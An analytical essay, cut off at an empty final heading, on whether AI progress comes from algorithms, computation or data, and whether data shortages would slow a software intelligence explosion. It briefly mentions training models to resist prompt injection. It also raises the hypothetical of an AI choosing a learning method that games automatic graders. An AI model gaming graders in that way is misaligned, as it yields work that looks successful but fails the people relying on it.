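In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate by Ho and others that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer algorithmic components from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

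Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the computation of 2023 gives the following account:

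| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The switch to transformers and the better balance make up 88% of the total in multiplicative terms. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data could explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, and they left data out of the total because they considered the published estimates of its effect, which range up to threefold, too uncertain. The largest models they trained had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a trend to about 100,000 times more computation.

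The second item in the table is also hard to label. In 2020, researchers advised developers to put most of their extra computation into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. This was a discovery about training, so it counts as algorithmic progress, but developers could benefit from it only by finding more text.

If most gains appear only at scale, some of what people call algorithmic progress is growth in computation. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger models of one modern design without inventing anything. Its efficiency would seem to rise by 63% a year if measured against LSTMs, but not at all if measured against ordinary transformers. Most earlier estimates didn't account for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes the same rate of progress at every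 scale because there wasn't enough data to test anything else. But scale can't explain all progress. Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 follow-up, Hans Gundlach argues against giving data most of the credit. GPT-2's training run covered about 100 billion tokens, but Gundlach estimates this was about ten passes over the same text. Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. Gundlach attributes much of the saving to avoiding repetition and choosing a better amount of text for each model, and suspects that higher-quality text accounts for only a two- to fourfold saving. His point about quality is fair, but avoiding repetition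 takes more distinct text, so a larger supply of data still helped.

Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A good part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's group measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and found that a few design changes account for most of the progress. Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions, and found that the choice of training text mattered more, at least for small models. Their measure is closer to practical capability, because people who buy AI care more about tasks than about predicting web pages, but developers can also raise their scores on it by training to the test.

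### A contest where the text stays the same

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what algorithms can add without better data. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight chips to a set accuracy at predicting web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Keller Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules, which allow almost any change except to the stream of training text.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the records with an AI's help. It first sorted them by how deep the idea was:

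| Depth | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Extra inputs that represent pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using a library | Upgrading PyTorch, a standard software package |

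Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and the deep ideas and the breakthrough added a further speedup of only about 1.5 times. One record's 30% gain came mostly from a newly released software tool. The official history lists four records as joint work by AI agents and people. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, similar to a typical human record from the same period.

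METR also sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contestants substantially adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Contestants therefore spent the early part of the contest catching up with published research, so the 31-fold gain in under two years overstates how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year.

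The record runs use less text as well as less time. Jordan reports that by early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, almost 14 times fewer than the 10 billion needed at the start, and was 15 times as fast. Muon alone made learning about 1.5 times as data-efficient as the usual method. Later contestants halved the time again, and Gundlach estimates that the number of operations kept falling along with it. Over the whole contest, faster code and better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1. The rules hold the model's size roughly constant, so the later runs must use even less text or fewer operations per token.

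Better algorithms can therefore replace a lot of data, at least when the extra data would have been more of the same. The fastest model of 2026 predicts web text about as well as the 2024 baseline did, but it has learned nothing that isn't in that text. The contest doesn't test whether better algorithms can make up for knowledge that the data lacks.

METR (2026) found in July 2026 that the average record since early 2025 had brought roughly the same percentage gain as earlier records, and estimated that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of skilled work. The estimate comes mainly from interviews with two contributors. On another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% gain, after about 10,000 runs.

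The contest's history contains only ideas that worked, and some of them won't work in larger models. Others will, and Muon has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. In October 2024, Jordan also made the model that then held the record about twelve times larger. It matched the largest GPT-2 on one test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

### What the laboratories buy

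None of these experiments covers post-training, which produced many of the gains of the past two years. Post-training data come less from the web and more from people whom AI companies pay. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the largest suppliers of such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes that most of it came from large AI laboratories. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including the cost of RL environments. Companies also use about 20% of their computation to generate data, according to guesses reported in Transformer, which would add billions at each company. These figures don't separate spending on RL environments from spending on demonstrations.

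Laboratories now get demonstrations from specialists. Suppliers pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, sample answers and the reasoning behind those answers. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training, and notes that Scale AI has moved from crowds of casual workers towards credentialed experts.

To make an RL environment, a builder first copies the software used for the work. Millidge describes near-perfect replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, as well as simulated terminals and file systems. The builder then adds tasks and a way to score them, such as an automatic test or a marking scheme. The start-up Mechanize bases its environments on real software, which already reflects many decisions by programmers about how a program should behave.

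An environment for the plumbing wholesaler's accounts would need a copy of the bookkeeping program and invented records that contain mistakes. An AI could produce much of this, but someone who knows accounting would still have to decide which mistakes are realistic and whether an unusual correction deserves full marks.

Such experts are hard to find. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI will read. The tasks have to come from skilled attackers, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Recording experts at their ordinary work doesn't yet solve the shortage, because current training methods can't make much use of unstructured recordings. McIntyre thinks this may change, but warns that builders who rush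 will "just produce slop".

### What the spending says about learning

Millidge sees this as a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking into code. Companies now pay experts for worked examples that a model learns to copy. Millidge argues that if every profession needs its own collection of examples, today's models lack the core of general learning, and covering all human skills this way would be very slow and expensive. This approach would resemble Cyc, with examples instead of axioms.

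The purchases do suggest that skills transfer poorly between fields today. If practice at law and mathematics had made OpenAI's models good enough at finance, the company would have had little reason to hire bankers. Forethought agrees that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent.

But a company will buy data whenever that is the cheapest way to get a skill, even if other ways exist. Dendral's builders relied on a chemist's knowledge for the same reason. Paying bankers for a few months costs much less than inventing an algorithm that can learn finance from as few examples as a trainee needs. A company would pay the bankers even if it knew it would have such an algorithm in five years.

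The amounts companies spend also make it hard to treat bought data as the main driver of progress. A company that spends sensibly divides its money between data and computation so that an extra dollar would help equally in either. If it spends ten times as much on computation as on bought data, a 1% increase in computation must be worth about ten times as much to it as a 1% increase in bought data. The real ratio is probably lower, since some of the computation serves customers. The calculation also applies only to small changes and leaves out web text, which was nearly free but essential to every language model.

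It also breaks down when money can't buy more of something in time, so McIntyre's shortage is better evidence for the data-bound view than the billions spent. No laboratory can double the number of expert attackers this year, whatever it pays. But a learner that needed a tenth as many examples could learn ten times as much from the same few experts.

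## Can a more efficient learner make up for missing data?

People who expect far more efficient learners usually point to children. As Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and has mastered a language by then. The leading AI companies mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, but Alibaba reported training its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words. That is about 250,000 times what the child heard.

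The gap has widened as training sets have grown. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) put it at 1,000- to 10,000-fold when the challenge began in 2023. But the ratio exaggerates how inefficiently models learn, because Qwen3 also learned chemistry, law and more than a hundred languages, and no thirteen-year-old knows all of that.

The BabyLM competition makes a fairer comparison by limiting models to roughly the amount of language a child gets, at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' own dataset is mostly speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a test of grammar, some of the 2025 entries roughly matched Llama 70B, a model trained on trillions of words. They did worse than both Llama and humans on language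 understanding. On a test that includes everyday knowledge, they mostly scored within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing.

So a model can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not much about the world. Children get some of that knowledge by seeing and touching things. It is less clear how much this helps them learn language, since blind children learn to speak with little trouble. BabyLM also has a track where models train on pictures with captions, and no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models. Few teams enter it, so this is weak evidence that pictures don't help.

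### Does evolution count as data?

A child doesn't start from nothing either, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain. Some people count this as a kind of pretraining. Whether they should depends on what is being measured, the information that evolution passed on or the experience it used.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Qwen3's training text would fill about 200,000 genomes. Even compressed several-fold, it would be far too large to fit in one. The genome has room for a learning algorithm and some useful assumptions, for example about faces and solid objects, but not for anything like the amount of text used to train a large model.

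Evolution drew on an enormous amount of experience, because every animal that ever lived was a test of a design. This is closer to researchers trying out learning algorithms than to a model reading text. For a child learning to talk, evolution therefore mostly counts as design rather than training data. But anyone who wants to build an equally good learner may also need a lot of feedback from the world to find the right design.

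Evolution can't have supplied data on skills that are only a few decades or a few thousand years old. Forethought gives the example of string theory, which people learn with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna. They learn it after twenty years of schooling, but still with far less reading than a language model.

### Twelve times the data, or twelve times the learner

A formula from 2022 gives a rough idea of how much efficiency is worth. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it to several hundred training runs while developing a model called Chinchilla:

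L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because what people write is not fully predictable. The last term, B/D^β, is the error added by having limited data, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28.

Halving that term requires D to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), which is about 12. Halving it again takes another factor of 12, or about 140 in all. A learner that is s times as efficient behaves as if it had sD tokens, so one that is twelve times as efficient would also halve the term without any new text.

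The factor of 12 is uncertain. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to its own small models and got a β of 0.435, which lowers the factor to about 5. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited the text but not the computation and got values of 0.23 to 0.24, which raise the factor to 18 to 20. The formula also assumes that a shortage of text hurts large and small models equally, but in the experiments in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it hurt large models more.

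D counts tokens on every subject, but only relevant data help with a particular skill. If there are none, s × 0 = 0 for every s, whatever the exponent. Reed writes that even enormous gains in sample efficiency "get you nowhere if the sum of relevant data is 0". He asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour for AI to get as far as it has. He thinks most other kinds of work are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

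The multiplication is right, but "relevant" isn't all or nothing. Data about one thing usually teach a learner a little about another, so the relevant data for a task are more like a weighted sum:

w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + …

Each weight w is the value, for this task, of one token from that source. Suppose an AI has a billion tokens of other firms' accounts, each worth a thousandth of a token from the plumbing wholesaler. Together they are worth a million of the wholesaler's tokens. A learner that generalises better raises the weights, so it has more relevant data without collecting any more.

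A more efficient learner can't increase the weight of data that have no connection to the question. It can't determine from other firms' accounts why a particular firm's bookkeeper posts rebates late, so those accounts provide no relevant data for that question.

### Fixed text, growing computation

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. If these trends continue, developers will have to use the extra computation on text their models have already trained on.

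The simplest way for a learner to get more from limited text is to read it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the first four passes over a text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the gains shrink quickly. The paper also notes that other methods keep helping well past that point.

Kim and colleagues tested two of these methods on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, too many passes or too large a model made the results worse, because the model memorised the training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, discourages this. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with that change the loss kept falling as the models grew. The researchers also used ensembling, which means training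 several models from different random starts and averaging their predictions.

Five models with 1.4 billion weights each, combined this way, did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The standard method already included repeated passes, so this is a gain over normal practice. But the loss was approaching a lower limit, and extending the trend to infinitely many models of infinite size gives a 5.17-fold gain. The estimated gain stayed above fivefold for larger collections of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

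Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can learn from its output. Kim and colleagues had eight models write new text and trained a single model, an eighth of their combined size, on that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A model trained on real text plus the output of one model of its own size even did better than its teacher. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the original text still contained information the teacher had not extracted.

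Xu and colleagues also hid random words in the input during training so that the model couldn't rely on memorised phrases. With strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

### A contest in data efficiency

The NanoGPT Slowrun reverses the speedrun contest by fixing the training text at 100 million tokens and allowing unlimited computation. In March 2026, a few weeks after the contest began, Q Labs, the company behind it, reported in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that an ensemble had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

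By June the figure was 12.9. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains a model in short cycles of two passes over the data. Each cycle starts with large adjustments to the weights, which push the model out of the solution it had settled on, and ends with small ones, which let it settle on another. The researchers save a copy at the end of every cycle, and each copy after the first few also learns from the predictions of the one before. They then use a small set of unseen text to set how much each copy counts in the joint prediction. When they limited the ensemble to eight copies, this step often favored a copy that was worse on its own but made different mistakes.

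The gains were levelling off. With 256 passes over the text, q0 reached a gain of about 12-fold, and with 960 passes it reached 12.9-fold, so nearly four times the training added less than 10%.

The headline number also overstates the method's benefit, because it is measured against a weak baseline. Four ordinary passes over the same text already give about a fourfold gain over that baseline, so the rest of the method adds a factor of about three, close to what Kim's group measured. Compared with a sensible baseline, using a great deal more computation has so far had the same effect as having three to five times as much text. By the 2022 formula, a fivefold gain would cut the data term by a little over a third.

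Kim and colleagues report a more impressive figure for mathematics. They took a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had finished general pretraining and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on maths tests, while a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But just over half of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens came from repeating the text and using smaller batches, which let the model adjust its weights more often, and the larger run did neither.

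### Would this work for the largest models?

Qin and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights, repeating the text up to dozens of times or having another model paraphrase it. The value of the extra passes always approached a ceiling, and the ceiling was lower for larger models and for models with more text per weight. Their fitted formula gives the following limits for repetition, at the usual 20 tokens per weight:

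| Size of model | Most that endless repetition is worth |
|---|---|
| 30 million weights | 15 times the original text |
| 600 million | 5 times |
| 3 billion | 3 times |
| 70 billion | 1.6 times |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they extend the trend well beyond anything the researchers trained. Paraphrasing stopped helping even sooner in large models. Qin and colleagues didn't test ensembles or models that learn from their predecessors, the two methods that produced much of the gain in the other experiments.

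Slowrun also uses an unusually large model for its text, with 18 weights for every token, whereas common practice is one weight for every 20 tokens. Extra computation helps most when the model is this large relative to its text. To match that ratio with Qwen3's training text, a developer would need a model with more than 600 trillion weights and would have to train many versions of it. The method is better suited to training on scarce text, such as the records of a small industry, than to pretraining on the whole web.

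BabyLM provides a little more evidence of levelling off. In 2024 scores rose strongly with computation, even though every entry had the same word limit. For 2025 the organisers capped the number of passes through the training data at ten, partly because children don't hear the same sentences dozens of times. No entry in the 100-million-word track then beat the previous year's winner, and the link with computation mostly disappeared. However, only four teams entered that track, and entries in the 10-million-word track beat the earlier best. The caps remain in place this year, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in the contest.

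Together, these methods fall far short of closing the 250,000-fold gap with children. They are simple methods that people found within about a year, and a quite different algorithm might do much better. But the results suggest that more computation alone won't close the gap.

### How much could an ideal reasoner infer?

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* argues that the ultimate limit on how much a learner can infer from a given amount of data is far beyond what humans achieve. It imagines a simulated world whose people are much cleverer than we are. One day the stars start to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures from outside the simulation. The pictures arrive very slowly, so the best minds on the planet have years to study each one. From a handful of pictures, they work out a good deal about the physics of the world outside.

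Yudkowsky concludes that people make terribly inefficient use of what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not at the top. His ideal reasoner starts with every possible explanation, gives simpler ones more weight, and drops those the evidence contradicts. Mandal and colleagues cite the same ideal, known as Solomonoff induction, as the inspiration for q0, which imitates it very crudely with a few hundred explanations instead of all of them.

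A physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that far too many theories fit so little data. Some arithmetic supports this. If the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Three positions are enough to estimate its acceleration, perhaps to within 10% if each pixel covers a millimetre, but any law under which apples fall at a steady acceleration would fit them. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's answer by less than one part in a billion. Over 2.2 centimetres, that difference is smaller than an atom and tens of millions of times smaller than the pixel, so the camera didn't record it and no amount of thought can recover it from the frames.

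This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who only said that the theory would be on the list. But it makes his claim much less useful, because a reasoner that has general relativity on a list with countless rivals doesn't know how gravity works. The list still has some value, since the reasoner can use it to choose the next observation. Einstein's 1915 theory predicted how far the Sun should bend starlight, and astronomers needed only a few photographs to check it, but they had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 to take them.

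The essay is more persuasive about data that people already have in bulk. An AI would start with the scientific literature rather than three frames of an apple, and that literature may contain a great deal that nobody has noticed. How much it contains depends on what people have recorded, and will differ between subjects such as protein chemistry and a wholesaler's rebates.

### Do learning algorithms transfer?

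If a very efficient learner is possible, a self-improving AI would presumably develop it inside a data centre, on tasks such as coding and mathematics. The learner would be of limited use if it learned nothing else well. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay that this worry confuses trained networks with learning algorithms. Trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks, and so in a sense do trained people, since a physicist can't simply start work as a doctor. But the same learning ability lets people master either subject. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, and researchers designed the transformer for text but later found that it also worked for images, sound and the control of robots.

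These cases are impressive, but people remember them because they transferred. AM's way of inventing concepts worked well on elementary mathematics and almost never on heuristics. AlphaZero's search requires the exact rules and a full view of the board, so it couldn't play poker without major changes. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would take all the algorithms that did well in one field, including the forgotten ones, and count how many did well in another.

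The human case also has a selection effect. People created modern jobs, so these are jobs that people could learn. There are surely other tasks that the brain is hopeless at learning, such as predicting by eye how a protein will fold, but those don't become jobs for people.

An algorithm can also work in a new domain without being as efficient there. In 2020, Google researchers applied the transformer to images. Trained on only about a million pictures, it did worse than older designs with built-in assumptions about images, but trained on hundreds of millions, it did better. Its ability to learn from a huge amount of data carried over. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that learns from very little data. Such an algorithm has to make stronger assumptions, which may suit code better than plumbing.

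The experiments on fixed text contain a small test of this, though only between fields that are all made of text. Xu and colleagues tuned their word-hiding method only on ordinary web text, and it still helped at all five model sizes when they trained on computer code. In the maths experiment by Kim and colleagues, repeated passes and ensembling still helped, but weight decay did not, although it had been essential on web text.

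### Reed's reply

Reed doubts that a data centre could produce such a learner. Evolution refined the brain on a vast range of real problems, and he doesn't see how isolated AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a similar range. They would have benchmarks, but benchmarks can mislead. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. An AI that chose its learning algorithm by such scores might get one that is very good at passing automatic grading but not as good at solving real problems.

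Davidson replies that AI companies are better placed than evolution, which did not select the brain for modern tasks. A company can develop an algorithm on code and mathematics, then see how fast it learns a complicated video game, specialist accounting software or old government computer systems, and keep only what transfers. It can also try a few tasks in the real world. But he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, and puts more hope in other routes, such as synthetic data and models that learn from what they read while they work.

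This last ability, in-context learning, is already far more efficient than training, because a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM's small models couldn't do it reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after a model had read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or at least 17 times as many words as a child hears. The efficient learner here is a product of data, much as Reed would expect. But the data were ordinary text on all sorts of subjects, which every AI company already has, not records of the tasks the model would later learn.

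Reed's argument is therefore stronger against the possibility of a perfect learner than of a good one. A company only needs an algorithm that learns most jobs from the data it can get, not one that is ideal for every job. The varied digital tests that Davidson proposes seem a reasonable guide for office work, which mostly involves text, tables and software. They are a much weaker guide for work that depends on slow feedback from customers or on handling physical things, because few digital tests have those features.

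## Would a lack of human data stop automated AI research from accelerating?

A company that wants a far more efficient learner could have its AIs look for one. Suppose they become good enough to do all of the company's AI research while its stock of chips stays about the same. Better software would let those chips run more AIs doing research, which would then improve the software faster. If progress keeps accelerating this way, people call it a software intelligence explosion. But progress might not keep accelerating, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

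### How r decides whether progress accelerates

Researchers compare these two effects with a parameter called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computation.

Suppose r is 2. Efficiency then doubles whenever cumulative effort grows 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/2 of the time, or about 71%. For any r, each doubling takes

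2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until something outside the formula stops them, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be.

If r were barely above 1, progress would speed up too slowly to feel much like an explosion. At r = 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take more than eight years.

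The newest estimate is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets it by dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. Earlier central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with computer vision at about 1.2. The language-model figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion is hard to rule out, but warn that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

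Tadepalli also argues that r isn't enough, because many weak researchers can't always replace a good one. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks will delay everything else. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

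### Two obstacles that would slow the loop

These estimates of r come from years when developers could still find better human data, which produced some of the measured efficiency gains. Tom Davidson's own forecasts extrapolate such trends. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, he concedes that his forecasts were too aggressive if data become much harder to improve once AIs take over the research.

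Davidson starts counting from the point when a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He guesses that the AIs and humans together might do ten times as much thinking as the humans alone. If thinking accounts for about half of software progress and computation for the rest, progress would speed up by a factor of roughly the square root of ten, or about three.

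At that point, Davidson expects AIs to be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but still worse at learning from a few examples. This weakness creates the first obstacle, which he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invented a successor to the transformer, no such material would exist for it. The AI could write a paper about its invention for the next model to train on, but a model that needs many examples would need far more than a few papers. AIs that had matched human researchers on the old techniques could fall behind them again on the new ones.

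A company could make up for the lack of human data by having its AIs write a large and varied body of examples, or by improving the way its models learn. It could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would then miss any benefits they offered. Davidson expects this extra work to become unnecessary once models can master a new idea without human writing about it. People also start with little experience of a new technique. An AI company could eventually build up that experience faster than people do by having thousands of copies of a model practise the technique at once.

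Davidson calls the second obstacle the "human-quality ceiling". So far, filtering and expert demonstrations have only brought data closer to the best human work. To go beyond that level, AIs would have to produce better demonstrations than any expert could, mostly by thinking for longer, which uses scarce computation. Davidson doesn't expect this to stop progress, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build RL environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves.

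It isn't clear how much slower progress would be above the ceiling. In many fields, data quality has been approaching the ceiling for some time. Davidson reasons that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. He says progress could even speed up. If data get gradually harder to improve as they near the ceiling, past trends already reflect that difficulty, and it would end once AIs had passed the ceiling. But he leans towards expecting a one-time slowdown, because constructing data from scratch differs from extracting what experts already know.

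Davidson is less worried about the quantity of data. A company can use the same dataset in every experiment, so more research doesn't require more data. With a fixed number of chips, it couldn't train on vastly more data anyway.

He would be surprised if the two obstacles more than doubled the length of the explosion, but he bases this on judgement rather than calculation.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

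Davidson mainly argues that the obstacles make every stage harder by about the same proportion, so they delay acceleration without preventing it. In his example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If the obstacles made each stage take 50% longer, the stages would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Progress would still be four times as fast in the second stage.

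Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step takes three quarters as long as the one before. If every step doubles efficiency, r is about 1.7.

| Step | No handicap | Constant 50% handicap | Handicap that compounds by 50% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.1 |
| All steps | 48 | 72 | No limit |

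The constant handicap adds two years to the total, but each step still takes three quarters as long as the last, so Davidson's arithmetic is right. When the handicap compounds, each step takes 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times as long as the one before, and progress keeps slowing. Halving r from 1.7 to 0.85 would have the same effect.

With these numbers, progress still accelerates as long as the handicap grows by less than a third at each step. The handicap might also grow faster than that for a while and then level off. If it compounded by 50% up to the fifth step and then stayed constant, progress would start to accelerate again, but the whole series would take about 135 months instead of 48. Davidson could therefore be right that data shortages won't prevent acceleration and still badly underestimate the delay.

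The paradigm tax depends a lot on how well AIs can teach their successors. Suppose each new technique builds on the one before. If AI-written material teaches the first technique as well as human writing would have, work on the second starts from an equally good position and the handicap stays constant. If the material passes on only 80% of the understanding each time, about a third of it remains after five techniques.

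Either could happen. R-Zero got worse after a few rounds of training on its own output, while J-Zero, which used a trained judge, kept improving. AI research has a more reliable check than either, because a company can train a model with the new technique and measure the result. If an AI misunderstands a technique it invented, some of its experiments should fail and expose the mistake. This makes a constant handicap more likely, at least in research where a test can measure success.

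A growing handicap is more likely where AI can improve only part of the process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one of them. The first doubling cuts the total cost by a quarter and the second by another eighth of the original, but the total reduction can never exceed half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

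So far, the research AI has done independently looks more like the easy part of research than the hard part. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite several researchers who say that AI agents contribute to frontier work but solve only the easier problems. If AI remains unable to do the harder part, the acceleration will end when the easier problems run out. A lack of data about how people do the harder part could be one reason AI can't do it.

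### Research skills that nobody recorded

Reed thinks data will be a problem from the start, because AIs need it to master research. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience. These skills include designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising ("taste"), coordinating dozens of projects, running clusters the size of small cities and making the chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

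Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that AI developers would need months of such recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Small delays like these could lengthen the takeoff by several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms.

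Taste matters for a software intelligence explosion, but chipmaking doesn't, since the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson largely agrees with Reed about taste. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good taste. Unless reinforcement learning starts to generalise better, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

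But an AI company is well placed to fill these gaps. The work happens in its own offices, so it can watch where its AIs go wrong, record its staff and ask them to explain their choices. It doesn't need an outsider's permission, as it would to read a wholesaler's ledger. Taste also seems to be at least partly learnable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Those decisions presumably involved methods that people already understood.

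A reader of Forethought's newsletter combined Reed's objection with the paradigm tax. The reader argued that taste goes out of date as a field changes, so researchers have to keep renewing it from the few examples a new technique provides. The reader therefore thought there was a good chance that real acceleration would be difficult or impossible until AIs could learn about as efficiently as people.

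Davidson's essay gives a partial answer. Early on, people would keep doing the work for which data are scarce, and without them AIs could manage by constantly checking and testing. This could start the loop, but if people had to keep supplying the taste, they would eventually limit its speed. Tadepalli's second condition concerns this limit, and Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over research tasks more than three times as fast as the condition requires. However, the estimate relies on timed software and research tasks that skilled people had completed, which are unlike choosing a research direction for the next two years.

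### What each round loses

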